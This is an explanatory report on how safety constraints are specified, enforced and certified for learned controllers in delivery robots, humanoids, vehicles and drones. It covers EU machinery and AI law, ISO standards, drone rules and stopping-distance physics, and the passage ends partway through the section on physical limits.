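# Constraints on Learned Controllers in Robots and Vehicles Outside Controlled Sites

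## What changes when a learned controller leaves the factory

Software controls delivery robots, driverless cars, farm machines and drones, and in a growing number of them part of that software is a learned policy. This is a rule, fitted to data or found by trial and error, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine's motors, brakes or steering. Nobody writes the rule line by line, and people usually can't work it out by reading the finished program.

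A constraint is a condition on the machine's state or actions that must hold whatever the policy outputs. For example, a robot must stay below a certain speed, or a drone must keep enough battery to land. Factories have enforced such constraints for decades, largely by designing the workplace around the robot. Pavements, fields, public roads and kitchens were not designed that way, so constraints there must be enforced by other means, and anyone who relies on them needs other grounds for believing they hold.

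### The control loop and the learned part of it

All these machines run the same loop many times a second. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (motors, brakes, steering gear) carry the command out. Then the sensors measure again. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write one turn of the loop as

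xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where xₖ is the state at step k, meaning the quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position, heading and speed. The command is uₖ, and wₖ is the disturbance, which might be a gust of wind or a loose paving slab. The function f stands for the physics of the machine. The policy, π, supplies the command: uₖ = π(xₖ). This notation flatters the policy a little, because a real machine has only sensor readings from which to work out its state, and outdoors those readings can be poor.

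An imaginary delivery robot can illustrate most of these ideas with numbers. The robot is a wheeled box that carries groceries along a pavement at 2 m/s, faster than most people walk. It detects obstacles at 1.2 m and starts braking 0.3 s after sensing them. Its controller commands wheel torque and steering angle. Whether the robot can stop in time also depends on its tyres' grip on that day's surface, which no software change can increase.

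Sidewalk delivery robots already run on learned policies. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma et al., 2026) describes a policy trained on 2,740 one-minute recordings, about 46 hours, of human operators remotely driving Coco Robotics' delivery robots through US cities. The policy takes in camera images, satellite positioning and a goal point, and outputs a path for the next eight seconds. Training adjusts the policy to match the operators' paths as closely as possible. The training objective has no term for the distance to a pedestrian, so if the policy keeps clear of people, it does so because the operators did.

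A known weakness of imitation is that the recordings seldom show how to get back off the grass, because good operators seldom drift onto it. A small steering error then puts the robot somewhere slightly unlike anything in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. To counter this, He and colleagues shifted the recorded paths, reconstructed the images a camera would have taken from the shifted positions, and paired those images with a route back.

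The team then tested the policy outdoors on routes of 20 to 400 m, with a person walking across the robot's path twice on each. The robot reached the goal 90% of the time and avoided the pedestrian 76% of the time. With an earlier policy that the team retrained on the same recordings, it reached the goal 70% of the time and avoided the pedestrian 29% of the time. On the 400 m route, human operators had to take over four times with the new policy and eleven times with the earlier one. The new policy is a large improvement, but it still failed to avoid the pedestrian 24% of the time, a rate no operator could accept without further protection.

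*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole machine stays within its limits. Information passes from the sensors through perception and planning to the wheels, and each handover can lose or distort some of it.

### What the factory supplied

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for the US workplace-safety agency's inspectors, describes the older arrangement, in which a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant. Employers work to keep them constant. Fences, interlocked gates and light curtains separate people from the robot, which usually goes into a safe state automatically when a worker enters the guarded space. A programmer who has to be inside works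 with the robot slowed to 250 mm/s or less, and holds a switch that lets it move only while the switch is in its middle position. The installer tests the robot on site before first use, and the employer periodically checks that conditions have not changed. Even two identical robots in one plant need separate risk assessments, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

| What the site supplies | What designers can then assume | What happens elsewhere |
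|---|---|---|
| Fences and interlocked gates | Nobody is in reach while the machine runs at speed | Pedestrians, children and dogs pass within arm's length |
| A flat, dry floor | Braking and balance are the same every day | Pavements have kerbs, ice and wet leaves; fields have mud and slopes |
| Known objects in known places | Sensors need to recognise only a short list of things | Loads fall off lorries; people at home move the furniture |
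| Trained staff | People know how the machine moves and keep clear | Passers-by, farm visitors and toddlers have had no training |
| Someone near a stop button | A person can halt the machine within moments | The nearest supervisor may be in another city, on a data link |

Which factory conditions a controller loses depends on where it goes. A public road keeps a good deal of structure. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) contrasts the road's lanes, signs and traffic laws with the pavement, where people change direction without warning, push prams and walk dogs. Streeter, head of safety at the delivery-robot company Serve Robotics, adds that conditions also vary between cities, with snow and ice in Chicago and afternoon thunderstorms in Miami. A field may hold very few people, but one night's rain changes the ground.

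Humanoid robots in homes pose a separate safety problem. Mobile robots in warehouses stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from people and stopping when someone comes close. One expert told Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, that this approach doesn't work for a humanoid, because it is only useful if it can touch things.

When a Serve robot reaches a state it cannot get out of by itself, a remote supervisor gives it corrective guidance. This works for a robot that has already stopped, but it cannot replace the stop button when a child steps out 1.2 m ahead.

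A robot on a pavement has people within its reach all day. In factories, workers may be within a robot's reach during installation, programming, testing and maintenance, and OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during this work.

### Where constraints come from

Some constraints are physical. A motor has a maximum torque, and a tyre can push against the ground only as hard as friction allows. No policy can break these limits, but a policy that commands more than they allow will not get the motion it commanded, and the machine can go out of control. If the delivery robot's policy commands harder braking than the tyres can deliver, the wheels lock, the robot slides on in the direction it was already travelling, and steering has almost no effect. Similarly, if a drone's policy commands full thrust from every rotor in order to climb, no rotor has thrust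 to spare for keeping the drone level.

A machine can break legal constraints, and people face the consequences afterwards. *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, a 2022 New Hampshire law, limits delivery robots to 10 mph on pavements, requires them to yield to pedestrians, and allows them to operate only while a human operator monitors or controls them. The speed limit can be written directly into software, but the law also forbids unreasonable interference with pedestrians, which is much harder to express as a number.

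At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots in Chicago rerouted at the same moment while leaving their station and ended up clustered on the pavement, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot may have kept to its own limits on speed and distance throughout. A group of robots can break a rule against obstruction even when no single robot has done anything wrong.

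Designers add their own constraints, usually to keep the machine well within the physical and legal ones. At Serve, these include the robot's weight, its maximum speed, rules about proximity to people, and a braking rate of about 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity), which Streeter gives as typical of pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The company surrounds its learned models with what Streeter calls a "rule-based guardrail system". Designed limits hold only if something enforces them, such as a speed limiter in the motor electronics or a safety filter that replaces dangerous commands before they reach the motors. Writing a limit into a requirements document does not enforce it, and rewarding the policy for respecting it during training only makes violations less likely.

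A designed limit can also depend on a physical one without anybody noticing. Braking at 0.5 g requires enough grip between the tyres and the ground. Ice does not provide it, so the vehicle will not stop as the guardrail commands. Streeter describes design targets but gives no test results, so his account does not show how often this happens.

### How strictly a constraint has to hold

Brunke and colleagues separate constraints on the command from constraints on the state. The first kind is easy to enforce, since a line of code can cap the torque. Constraints on the state, such as staying in a lane or keeping clear of a pedestrian, are harder because whether they can be met depends on what happened earlier. Once a robot is half over the kerb, there may be no command that keeps it from going over. Enforcing these constraints therefore means keeping the machine inside its safe set, the states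 from which it can still avoid breaking them.

For either kind, an engineer can write the constraint as a function c that is positive when something is wrong. For the delivery robot c could be the required clearance from a pedestrian minus the actual clearance. Brunke and colleagues then distinguish several strengths of requirement:

- A hard constraint requires cₖ ≤ 0 at every step k.
- A probabilistic constraint requires Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step, for a stated probability p.
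- A constraint on an average requires E[Σ cₖ] ≤ d, so that the expected total over a whole run stays within a budget d.
- A soft constraint permits cₖ to rise above zero but charges a penalty when it does.

A constraint on average clearance lets a long stretch of generous clearance cancel out one collision. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the violations, but a policy may still stay within its limit despite a few serious ones.

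The strictness of the probabilistic form depends on what the probability refers to. If p = 0.999 applies separately to each step, a controller that takes ten steps a second is allowed one violation every 100 seconds on average. The same value would be far stricter if it applied to a whole trip.

Hard constraints are also limited, because their guarantee covers only the disturbances included in the model. A proof that assumes slopes of up to five degrees does not cover an eight-degree ramp.

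The appropriate form of constraint depends on the harm. A limit on the average is reasonable for noise or energy use. For contact with a pedestrian, most people would want a hard constraint or, failing that, a probability very close to one of avoiding contact over a whole trip.

### Stated conditions, safe states and two kinds of checking

Since every guarantee rests on assumptions about the surroundings, designers have to write those assumptions down. They do this in the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, road types) in which a system is designed to work. For the delivery robot it might be "paved footways in the city centre, in daylight, without snow". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated cars, buses and lorries, uses the term in the same way, and ISO (2023), the international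 standards body, has published a common vocabulary and format for such descriptions. Some of the real conditions at the place of deployment may lie outside the design domain. For example, an unforecast snow shower can put the delivery robot outside its domain within a few minutes. BSI (2023), the British standards body, therefore has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions.

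A robot needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, the European Commission uses the term "minimal risk condition", in which the vehicle is stable and stopped. Stopping is often the right response for a delivery robot too, but much less often when it is halfway across a pedestrian crossing.

Some machines cannot be stopped safely by cutting their power. A humanoid robot would fall over, so its emergency stop has to be a fallback controller, which is simpler, separately checked, and brings the robot to a steady stance with both feet on the ground. The fallback controller will fail from some postures, so pressing the button at the wrong moment causes the fall it was supposed to prevent. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated the stop from many states along the robot's normal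 movements and trained a network to predict the probability of success. When that probability drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor triggers the stop early, while it can still work. Sun and colleagues carried the method over to a real humanoid, but only for a known task in a known environment. The safety standard that ISO is preparing for self-balancing robots is still a committee draft and covers only industrial settings.

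A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, for instance "from 2 m/s, stop before touching any obstacle detected at 1.2 m". Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. For this example, a team could place boxes in front of the robot and measure where it stops. Validation means checking that the specification is right for the place where the system will work, because a robot can pass every verification test and still be unfit for its street. The team would check whether 1.2 m is enough where children run out from between parked cars, and whether "obstacle" includes a glass door or a taut dog lead.

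Learned policies make both checks harder. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events in time, whereas a neural network works on pixels and internal features, so there is often no explicit specification to check the network against. A learned policy can also fail without anything breaking. The European Commission distinguishes hazards that come from malfunctions from hazards that arise with every part working as built, and gives missed detections as an example of the latter. A policy that overlooks a wheelchair user in low sun is a hazard of this second kind, so an inspection for faults would find none.

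Several kinds of evidence can show whether constraints hold. For the delivery robot, engineers can measure the grip of the tyres and the delay before braking. A proof can use those measurements to show that a safety filter always brakes in time, under the conditions the proof assumes. Experiments in simulation, in laboratories and on real streets test whether the assembled machine behaves as the proof predicts. Fleet records show how often different events happen over many ordinary trips, and incident investigators work out why a constraint failed. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument, which a regulator can accept or refuse.

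## What laws and standards fix in advance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the limits that most robots sold in Europe must keep within. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. (Some older accounts, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected.) Mahler (2024) observes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Regulation doesn't use the word "robot". Its definition of machinery still covers nearly every robot, since it includes roughly any powered assembly of linked parts of which at least one moves.

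The mandatory safety requirements are in Annex III. They specify results, and the manufacturer chooses the technique. If the manufacturer chooses to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Most of the numbers are in the standards, so a manufacturer usually needs to read them alongside the annex to find out what a robot may do.

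### Duties of the control system

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets duties for control systems. Some apply to every machine, and others only to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with some degree of autonomy. The table lists the duties that matter most for a learned policy, using the imaginary delivery robot as the example.

| Duty | Applies to | For the delivery robot |
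|---|---|---|
| Stay within the "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving systems | It carries groceries along mapped pavements and does not turn into a car park |
| No change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even during learning | All control systems | Learning from last week's trips may improve its routes but may not shorten its braking distance margin |
| Nothing may prevent a stop after a stop command | All control systems | No later output from the policy can cancel the braking |
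| Correction must be possible at all times | Self-evolving systems | Staff can correct or withdraw a faulty policy |
| Record data on safety-related decisions | Self-evolving systems with software-based safety functions | The robot logs what its person detector reported before it braked, or failed to |

The duty to stay within the movement space is a hard constraint, since the European Union sets no acceptable probability of leaving it. However, the manufacturer defines the space. If it is defined as "all pavements in the city", the constraint keeps the robot off the road but doesn't affect how closely it passes a pram. Staying within the space also requires accurate positioning. If a satellite position is wrong by two metres, the robot can end up in the road while its software still places it on the pavement.

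The rule about learning allows a machine to keep learning after sale, but it requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. It also forbids the machine and its operators from making changes that could lead to a hazardous situation. The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, which is difficult when the policy will keep changing for years. A manufacturer can make this easier by keeping the safety filter fixed and letting only the policy learn, because the assessment can then assume that the policy might output anything.

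The manufacturer has to make two kinds of record possible: a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload, and data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year from collection. Their only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured pedestrian no right to see them. A log of a network's inputs and outputs can show that the network failed to detect something, but not necessarily why.

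The "shall not" requirements in Annex III are less absolute than they sound. Under the annex's opening principles, a manufacturer that can't meet some objectives because of the state of the art has to come as close as possible. The requirements also apply only to use under the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in foreseeable abnormal situations. Much therefore depends on how honestly the manufacturer describes the operational design domain. For example, a manufacturer that sells a delivery robot in Helsinki has to treat snow as foreseeable.

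### Machines that travel without a driver

A separate chapter of Annex III covers mobile machines. The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The delivery robot fits this definition.

Section 3.3.3 gives the manufacturer two ways to protect people from such a machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices intended to detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a risk. Both may be needed, depending on the risk assessment. Factories use enclosed zones, which would also suit a quarry or a fenced orchard. Nobody can fence off a public pavement, so the manufacturer has to rely on detection there. The Regulation does not specify a detection distance, a minimum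 obstacle size or a tolerable rate of misses.

The same section requires braking that is safe under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions "allowed for". A manufacturer must therefore either allow for ice and make the robot stop safely on it, or have some way of recognising icy pavements and keeping the robot off them.

Section 3.2.4 concerns the supervisory function, which lets a person oversee an autonomous machine remotely without watching it continuously. Where a machine needs this function, the supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. The supervisor may take these actions only while the machine's protective devices are working and its working area is visible, directly or by camera. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. Its control system must perform the safety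 functions by itself, so a manufacturer can't use a remote supervisor in place of a person detector.

This differs from the New Hampshire law on delivery robots, which allows them to operate only if a human operator monitors or controls them. The Regulation may also restrict the guidance that Serve's remote supervisors give to stuck robots. A supervisor could move the robot to a safe position, but apparently could not steer it through the rest of the delivery. A person who guides a machine by remote control is a "driver", and separate rules require remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

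Two requirements can conflict when a machine loses its data link. Section 3.2.4 does not allow the machine to operate while its supervisory function is inactive, and section 1.2.6 requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation. If the delivery robot loses its signal halfway across a road, stopping at once complies with section 3.2.4 but may breach section 1.2.6. The sensible reading is that the robot should finish crossing and stop on the far pavement, but the wording leaves this unclear. Official guidance might clarify it, but the drafters were still finalising their notes on autonomous mobile machines in autumn 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page that the safety-software company IBF Solutions keeps up to date.

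### Which learning systems need outside assessment

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. For six categories in Part A of Annex I, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Four of the categories are mechanical, such as vehicle-servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machines with such systems built in.

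The manufacturer can choose between three procedures, listed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). Broadly, the notified body examines a representative design (type examination), audits the manufacturer's quality system (full quality assurance) or checks an individual machine (unit verification). Where the learning system is built into a machine, the notified bodies have agreed to assess only that system, which follows the Regulation's wording.

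Whether a learned policy needs outside assessment therefore depends on what it does. Suppose a learned policy chooses the delivery robot's path, while a laser scanner with a fixed program triggers the brakes whenever something comes too close. The policy performs no safety function, so no notified body has to examine it. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, the network performs a safety function, and a notified body has to assess it if its behaviour also counts as self-evolving.

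The scanner is easier to bring to market. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I. A manufacturer can self-declare a Part B product if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. A conventional safety function beside a learned policy is therefore likely to be cheaper and quicker to approve. It is also easier to check, because the scanner's program has a short specification.

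This arrangement has drawbacks. A simple scanner can't distinguish a child from a carrier bag, so the robot will sometimes stop for the bag. It also reacts only to what is already close, whereas a camera network might recognise a running child earlier. The policy still determines the situations in which the scanner has to work. If the robot takes a blind corner at full speed, a person may appear too close for it to stop. The conventional function therefore needs to limit speed near corners as well as trigger the brakes.

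The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk, so the manufacturer's label does not decide whether a policy performs one. If the risk assessment relies on the policy's tendency to give pedestrians room, the policy is arguably performing a safety function.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The disagreement is about networks that learn before sale and then stop. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that most machine-learning models adjust their parameters during training and run with fixed parameters once deployed. It nevertheless reads the Regulation as covering these models. On its reading, a system trained in advance still has self-evolving behaviour if its training enables it to adapt what it does.

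*Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), published by the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, takes the opposite view. It places fully trained AI outside both learning categories, citing recital 55 of the Regulation. Both organisations have a financial interest in the question, because Intertek sells assessments and the association's members would have to pay for them.

The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, an engineering reference work from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing. Annex III also mentions a "learning phase" of the machine itself and hazards from its intended evolution, which suggests that the lawmakers had in mind machines that change after sale.

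The purpose of Part A supports the opposite conclusion. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new technology. Both conditions hold for a network with fixed parameters almost as much as for one that keeps learning. Even if the fixed network's behaviour is stable, the manufacturer can't infer from that how often it will fail to detect a person.

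The dispute may not matter much for a person detector that is sold separately. Even if the narrow reading takes it out of Part A, it is still a Part B device, and the manufacturer can't use self-declaration without harmonised standards that cover its neural network. The dispute matters more for a robot manufacturer that builds its own detector into its own machine. This detector is not a separate product, so on the narrow reading it appears to fall outside both lists, and the manufacturer could do the assessment itself.

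No official answer existed weeks before the Regulation was due to apply. The European Commission has released four chapters of its guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat restraints, but IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the drafters had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. Even when complete, the guide will not bind courts. Industry representatives have asked the Commission to postpone the provisions on cybersecurity and AI, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

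### Machines the Regulation leaves out

The exclusions in Article 2 remove many of the machines that run on learned policies. The main ones are:

- cars, lorries and buses that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law, apart from machinery mounted on them
- agricultural and forestry tractors under their own approval law, again apart from mounted machinery
- means of transport by air, water and rail, and aviation products so far as aviation law covers the relevant safety requirements
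- machines specially designed for military or police use
- research machines for temporary use in laboratories
- household appliances for domestic use, so far as EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them

A driverless car goes through vehicle approval under EU legislation and UN rules. A pavement robot generally does not, because the EU's car-approval law covers motor vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h. The Machinery Regulation does not cover a driverless tractor but may cover the sprayer mounted on it. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a humanoid sold to do housework, because it excludes household appliances without mentioning robots, and a general-purpose humanoid is not clearly an appliance.

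A machine built for temporary use in a laboratory needs no CE mark under the Regulation, so a machine described in a research paper may not have one. This exclusion no longer applies once a company sells the same design for use on a farm.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk and gives their providers duties on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A robot with a learned person detector could have fallen under both laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk body, gives autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples.

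In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, but a few of its articles still do, including the one that sets out which systems are high-risk.

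The Commission now has to put corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The new requirements have to reflect these parts of the AI Act:

- Chapter III, Section 2, on risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
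- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping logs
- Article 72, on monitoring products after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The amendment changed only Articles 8, 20 and 47 of the Machinery Regulation, which deal with the Commission's new task and how manufacturers can show conformity. It left unchanged the existing duties in sections 1.2.1, 3.2.4 and 3.3.3, the list in Annex I and the start date of January 2027. Until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can use those listed under the AI Act and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

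From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, Annex III covers learned safety functions only through its general rules and its few clauses on self-evolving systems. The delay matters little, because the AI Act's own duties for AI in products will not apply before 2 August 2028 either. The risk is that the delegated acts will be weaker or vaguer than the duties they replace. EUROGIP likewise notes that the effect will depend on their precise content. The change was contentious from the start, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, had supported the move but warned during the negotiations that a "halfway solution" might create more confusion than it removed.

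It is not yet clear how many machines the new requirements will cover. The European Union also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not perform a safety function, but the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, so describing a driving policy as a convenience may not exclude it. Mahler notes that the need for a notified body also helps determine which systems the AI Act covers. If so, the dispute over "self-evolving", which affects the choice of assessment procedure, could also decide which learned safety functions have to meet the new requirements.

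### How standards turn a duty into a number

The Machinery Regulation requires that a fault in a control system not lead to a hazardous situation. No physical device can meet that requirement with certainty. Standards therefore limit how often a safety function may fail, which turns the hard constraint into a probabilistic one.

The main standard for this, ISO 13849-1, uses five performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, or

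10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶

where PFH stands for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. It becomes an accident only if somebody needs protection before anyone notices the fault.

To find the level a function needs, the designer considers how severe an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If people are often exposed to a risk of serious injury, the function needs level d when they can usually get out of the way and level e when they can't.

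The designer then calculates whether the proposed circuit reaches the required level. Suppose the parts that trigger the brakes fail dangerously once in 100 years on average. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, just too often for level d. A second, independent set of parts can greatly reduce the rate, because the brakes then fail only if both sets fail before anyone repairs the first fault. The designer must also allow for faults that the self-tests miss and for causes, such as water in the housing, that can disable both sets together.

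Level d is a demanding target for a single machine. Even at the highest failure rate it allows, the average time between dangerous failures is more than a century of continuous running. But a fleet of a thousand delivery robots, each working ten hours a day, runs for 3.65 million hours a year. At level d, the operator should expect between about one dangerous failure every three years and nearly four a year.

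### Why a neural network does not fit the calculation

The calculation works because engineers know roughly how often relays, sensors and processors break. They can also estimate how often the computer that runs a neural network will break. But the network itself does not wear out, and the hardware failure rate does not include cases where the network fails to detect a person while the hardware is working.

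How often a network misses people depends on where the robot is. The same network, with the same parameters, might rarely miss anyone on a bright weekday but miss far more people on a wet night. The hourly rate of misses combines the chance of missing a person with the number of times per hour the robot needs to detect one, and both vary from street to street.

If the delivery robot needs to brake for a person once an hour, its detection must fail less than once in a million such encounters to stay below the upper limit of level d. The sidewalk policy that He and colleagues tested failed to avoid the pedestrian in 24% of cases. The crossings were staged, and nobody had designed the policy as a safety function, but at that failure rate, a robot that depended on it once an hour would exceed the limit by a factor of 240,000.

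Duplicating a neural network helps less than duplicating a relay. Two networks trained on similar images may both fail to detect a person in a dark coat, and ten images taken within one second do not give ten independent chances to detect that person. A calculation that treats such errors as independent will underestimate the failure rate.

For ordinary software, safety standards rely less on failure rates than on a development process in which people write a specification, review the code against it and test each part. That process also has trouble with a learned detector, which has no hand-written rules to review. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), a German article from when the EU was drafting these laws, raised this difficulty for controls that protect people from moving machine parts. According to the article, designers of complex neural networks often could not satisfactorily explain their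 system's behaviour, even afterwards, yet the manufacturer would still have to assess the risk. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, from German universities and a sensor manufacturer, likewise find that traditional safety assurance falls short for AI-based safety systems.

Testing could in principle supply the network's missing failure rate. It would take about three million representative hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour. A manufacturer who then retrains the network can't simply apply the result to the new version. For now, the practical solution is usually to assign the performance level to a conventional function beside the network. That level applies only to hazards that function can detect.

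### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use, including limits on the force of contact with people. Both parts apply only in industrial environments, according to *Robotics* (2024), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. In a proposal for a newer standard, ISO adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The standard therefore does not cover an industrial arm that travels along a pavement on wheels, both because the arm is outside an industrial environment and because it is mobile.

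ISO 13482 covers robots that work among the public. The 2014 edition dealt with personal care robots, and the revision extends to service robots in personal and professional use. BSI attributes the change to the growth of the market and the variety of robots now sold, each with its own hazards. The revision includes requirements on physical contact between robots and people and more information on functional safety, the field that includes performance levels. It does not cover industrial or medical robots.

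ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, but in June 2026 it was still in the approval phase and the 2014 edition remained the published standard. The draft that ISO (2024) released for comment had no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic or carrying people. Unless the final text adds them, the standard will apply to a delivery robot meeting people on the pavement, but other rules will be needed for when it crosses the road.

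Robots that balance actively, on legs or wheels, have no dedicated standard yet. The draft for them, ISO 25785-1, had reached committee consultation by June 2026. It covers robots in industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover robots that people ride or wear, robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, or hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their applications.

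DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists the same draft as a future European standard. The standard could eventually help manufacturers show conformity with the Machinery Regulation, but only for workplaces in its scope. For a humanoid in a kitchen, the draft refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. Another project, ISO 25874, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO lists it as a working draft, an earlier stage than the others.

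A manufacturer can still sell a robot that no suitable standard covers, but it must show directly that the robot meets Annex III. If an authority asks whether a detector is reliable enough, the manufacturer has no published figure to cite.

### Numerical limits for drones

For drones, by contrast, aviation authorities write many numerical limits directly into the operating rules, so an operator can look up the maximum height without a risk assessment. The main rules for ordinary small drones are the EU's "open" category, under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, and Part 107 of the US aviation regulations, which covers most commercial flights.

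| Limit | EU open category | US Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 120 m from the nearest point of the ground, with an exception for tall obstacles | 400 ft (122 m) above the ground, or above a structure if the drone stays within 400 ft of it |
| Weight | Less than 25 kg | Less than 55 lb (25 kg) |
| Zones | National governments can ban or restrict flights in geographical zones | Flights in controlled airspace, such as that around many airports, need permission |
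| Identification | Drones in classes C1, C2 and C3 broadcast their identity and position | Drones generally broadcast their identity and position, unless they fly in an approved identification area |
| Flight beyond sight | Not allowed, apart from limited exceptions such as a short-range follow-me mode | Needs a waiver |

These limits are much easier to write into software than a duty not to create a hazard, but measuring whether a drone is within them can be difficult. Many drones use air pressure to estimate their height above the take-off point. A drone that takes off from a hilltop and flies level over a valley can be 200 m above the ground while its display reads 50 m. To enforce the legal limit, the drone needs a terrain map or a sensor that measures the distance to the ground.

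The EU requires drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a geo-awareness function, which warns the pilot when the drone may breach airspace limits. The warning does not change the drone's course, so if a learned policy is flying, someone still has to connect the airspace data to a function that can override the policy.

The EU rules also restrict autonomy directly. They prohibit autonomous operations, defined as those in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, in the open category. A learned policy may fly the drone in that category as long as a pilot can take over. Autonomous flights, and most flights beyond the pilot's sight, belong in the "specific" category or, for the highest risks, the "certified" one. In the specific category, the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, but can make some flights under standard scenarios by submitting a declaration instead. One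 standard scenario permits flights beyond the pilot's sight over a controlled area in a sparsely populated place, up to 1 km from the pilot, or 2 km with observers.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a new Part 108 in August 2025 to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. The proposal would keep the 400 ft ceiling and move much of the responsibility from the pilot to the operating company. Until a final rule takes effect, an operator under Part 107 must apply for a waiver for such flights and explain how the drone will avoid aircraft that the pilot cannot see.

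## Physical limits and how they are measured

A rule that caps a robot's speed or requires it to brake for pedestrians works only if the robot can slow down when its controller commands it to. Its ability to slow down depends on the ground, the motors, the battery and, for a legged robot, the position of its feet. These vary from street to street and hour to hour, so engineers have to measure or estimate them, and any error carries over into later calculations.

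### Stopping distance

A vehicle travels some distance before its brakes act. At speed v, with a delay t between sensing an obstacle and braking, that distance is vt. Friction then slows the vehicle. On level ground the tyres can push with a force of at most μmg, where m is the vehicle's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a number for how well two surfaces grip each other. Over a braking distance s, this force has to absorb the vehicle's kinetic energy, so μmgs = ½mv². The mass cancels, and the total stopping distance is

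d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The delivery robot, moving at 2 m/s with a delay of 0.3 s, travels 0.6 m before it starts to slow, which is half of its 1.2 m detection distance.

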